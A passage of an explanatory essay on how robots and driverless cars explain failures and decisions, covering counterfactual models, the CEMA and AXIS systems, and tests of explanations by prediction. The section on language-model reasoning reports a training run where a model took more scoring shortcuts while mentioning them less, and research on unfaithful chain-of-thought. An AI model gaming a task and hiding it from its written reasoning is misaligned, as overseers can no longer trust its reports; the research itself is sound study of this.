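3. Keep one error and draw the other at random many times. If the camera is typically off by 1 cm and the gripper by 1.5 cm, a 3 cm gripper error brings down a block that would otherwise have stayed in about 23 of 100 placements. A 1 cm camera error does so in about 3.

The robot would therefore report the gripper's error, and an engineer would know to check the gripper before the camera. But Cannizzaro and colleagues only planned their experiments on explanations. They intended to compare the robot's explanations with the causes people name. This would show whether the explanations sound right to people, but not whether they are correct, because people can be wrong about why a tower fell.

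### Explaining a failure by the nearest success

A simpler method had already run on real robots. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) built a causal model from 20,000 simulated drops of one 5 cm cube onto another. They chose each drop's position, height and colours at random, so that no hidden factor could affect both these choices and the outcome. In the learned model, success was linked to position and height but not to colour.

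The model sorts each measurement into ranges. When a stack fails, a program moves one measurement to a neighbouring range, then tries combinations of changes, until the predicted chance of success passes 80 percent. The explanation is the difference between the failure and this nearest success. For example, a cube dropped from 5 cm up and 1.5 cm off-centre had a 58 percent chance of staying on. In the next height range down, the chance was 91 percent, so the explanation was that the robot had dropped the cube from too high. Moving the cube one range closer to the centre would also have worked. The program reported the height only because of its search order.

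Two real robots then made 180 drops each. The model scored 71 percent for one robot and 69 percent for the other on how closely its predicted success rates matched the real ones. A similar model for dropping a ball into plates, bowls and glasses scored 72 percent. The cube model was least accurate for higher drops, because real cubes started to fall off at lower heights than simulated ones. An explanation could therefore leave out a height that mattered.

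Cannizzaro and colleagues point to another weakness. When chance affects the outcome, the nearest success can differ from a true counterfactual. Dropping a cube from lower down makes success more likely in general, but if this particular cube fell because the gripper twisted it, it might have fallen from the lower height too.

In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro next used their models to predict failures before the robot acted. If the model predicts a failure, the robot switches to the nearest option that should succeed, and the change also serves as an explanation. They tested this on 40,000 simulated attempts at each task.

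| Task | Failures without a model | Failures with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking one cube | 74% | 1.9% |
| Stacking three cubes, using a model of a single drop | 81% | 18% |
| Stacking three cubes, using a model of all three drops | 81% | 20% |

The improvement looks larger than it would for a competent robot, because the uncorrected drops were at random positions. Always aiming for the middle would probably have prevented most of the failures too. The models also wrongly predicted failure for 42 percent of the single cubes that would have stayed on and 91 percent of the towers that would have stood. An unnecessary correction does little harm here, but the robot would often be explaining a failure that would not have happened.

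The most convincing result comes from a real robot that stacked three cubes, each slightly off-centre in the same direction. The model of a single drop rated none of the drops as risky, but the tower fell at the third cube in all three trials. The model of all three drops identified the first cube's position as the cause, and after the robot corrected that position, the tower stood in all three trials. A second tower also went from three failures to three successes. These trials test the explanations directly, because changing the identified cause changed the outcome, but they cover only two towers.

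### Explaining a driving decision

Passengers are more likely to ask why a car chose to do something than why something fell. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a system called CEMA that answers such questions about a simulated driverless car:

1. It goes back to a moment before the decision.
2. It simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued, using the car's own model of how other vehicles behave.
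3. It finds which actions by other vehicles tended to accompany the decision, and what the car gained by it, such as a shorter journey.
4. A program with fixed grammar rules turns the highest-ranked causes into a sentence.

In one scene, the car changes lanes because the vehicle ahead is slowing down to turn right, and staying behind it would take longer. CEMA's explanations agreed with experts' explanations in four scenes, and CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers increased one scene to 20 vehicles. But it ranks causes by correlation across the simulations rather than changing them one at a time. If two actions usually happen together, such as slowing down and turning, both can rank highly even when only one affected the decision.

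Two surveys also tested the explanations on people. In the first, 54 people watched animations of the scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people rated explanations on a five-point scale without having to judge whether they were true. For each scene, the pool contained five explanations from CEMA and the 25 best-rated human ones. CEMA's scored 0.16 points higher on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the survey didn't highlight which explanations came from CEMA, their lead was 0.22 points, which was statistically significant.

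Half of the 200 participants answered questions about their trust in driverless cars before reading the explanations, and half answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher among those who answered afterwards. We can't attribute this difference to CEMA, because most of the explanations in the pool came from people. Participants who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted the cars more, but this may be because people who already trust such cars like explanations that justify the cars' actions. The study also didn't test whether people trusted the car more when it was right than when it was wrong. An explanation that raises trust in both cases could make passengers less safe.

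### True to the model, true of the world, useful to the listener

In another scene, the car enters a junction without giving way. Asked whether this could have caused a collision, CEMA answers that it would not have, because another vehicle had stopped to turn left. That is an accurate report of the simulations. On a real road, the answer would also depend on whether the other driver was really waiting. An explanation can have three properties, and having one doesn't guarantee the others:

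- It is true to the model if it names what actually led the system to its decision. Researchers often call this faithfulness.
- It is true of the world if the named cause really had that effect.
- It is useful to the listener if it helps them predict the system, correct it or decide when to rely on it.

A hybrid has an advantage on faithfulness as long as the model that chose the action also produces the explanation. An engineer can then check the explanation by rerunning the model. But a faithful explanation can still be wrong about the world. In the Tempe crash, a faithful explanation would have been that the car kept going because the object was stationary or in another lane. This would have helped an engineer find the fault, but it was false and would have misled a passenger.

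A causal model that leaves out a variable can identify the wrong cause of a failure, as the overhanging box shows. Suppose a hybrid treats every box as evenly filled, so that in its equations a box can fall only if it overhangs by more than 10 cm. It measures an overhang of 9 cm, but the box falls because there is a hammer in the outer end. Working backwards from the fall, the hybrid will conclude that the camera misread the overhang by more than 1 cm. This explanation follows from the model's equations, but it is wrong. An engineer who believes it will recalibrate a camera that works, and the next box with a hammer in it will still fall.

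Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's own models show a milder version of the problem. Their first model of a single drop was trained on heights spread evenly up to about 10 cm and included height as a cause of failure. For the tower model, about two thirds of the training drops came from below 3.6 cm, where height made no measurable difference, and the model left height out as a cause. A robot using the tower model could drop a cube from 10 cm, see it bounce off, and fail to give the height as the reason.

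An explanation that is true in both senses may still not be useful. If lowering a cube and moving it sideways would both have prevented a fall, it is more useful to report the change the listener can make. A program that stops at the first change that works cannot choose between them. A simple improvement would be to list every equally small change that would have worked.

### Reasoning that a language model writes

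Language models can explain their answers in fluent text, and can mention things no engineer wrote a variable for, such as a police officer's hand signal. But the text may omit what drove the answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, and looked for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task properly.

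Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The run was small and contributed to no released model.

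Written reasoning is often much more faithful than that. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models argued plausibly for the same answer both times, which can't be right. The rate of this reached 13 percent in one model but was 0.04 percent in another. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models' reasoning will become less useful for monitoring them as they grow more capable. In physical systems, the link between stated reasoning and action can already be weak. For example, Alpamayo's stated direction matched its planned path about as often as expected by chance.

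An explanation of an end-to-end network's behaviour doesn't have to come from the network itself, though. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a successor to CEMA that needs only a simulator and a driving policy that can run in it. A language model queries the simulator over several rounds, in which it can remove a vehicle, add one, or make one turn at a chosen moment. It then writes an explanation from the results. The same method could show that a neural network stops braking when the pedestrian is removed from the scene, even if nobody can interpret the network. This narrows the hybrid's advantage, but the experiment only shows which changes affect the network's behaviour, while a hybrid's engineers can also follow the calculation that links a change to its effect. The language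 model in AXIS could also misreport the simulation results, a risk that CEMA's fixed grammar rules avoid.

### Testing explanations by prediction

A useful explanation should help people predict what the system will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test for this. A predictor sees a question, a model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again after reading the model's explanation, and any improvement measures how much the explanation helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar test with people as well as language models.

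Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS in ten driving scenes with five language models, partly by measuring whether its explanations helped predict where a vehicle was heading. Explanations based on the simulator improved these predictions by 23 percent for four of the five models, and raised ratings of correctness by at least 7.7 percent for all five. But another language model made the predictions and gave the ratings. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such judges can make predictions without relying on the explanation, so a good prediction doesn't prove that the explanation helped, or that it would help a person.

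A plausible causal story can also make predictions worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two language models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models to predict what would happen if the input changed. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong. The models had described what-if cases without running them. A hybrid does run them, which helps guard against invented answers, but in the case of the hammer its answer would be equally specific and wrong.

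No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a causal model's explanations help people predict what a robot or car will do, or trust it at the right times. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to measure trust. After each video of a robot moving objects, participants bet money on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. Their confidence fell after failures and recovered once they saw the robot succeed, without any explanation. A study of explanations would therefore need a comparison group that watches the robot but gets no explanations.

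Such a study could have people bet on whether a robot will set down each of a series of boxes safely. Half of them would also read the causal model's explanation of each earlier result. Some boxes should have a hidden weight that the model leaves out. If the explanations are useful, people who read them will bet on the robot more often than the others when it is about to succeed and less often when it is about to fail. If they bet on it more often in both cases, the explanations have increased their trust in the robot without helping them predict when it will succeed.
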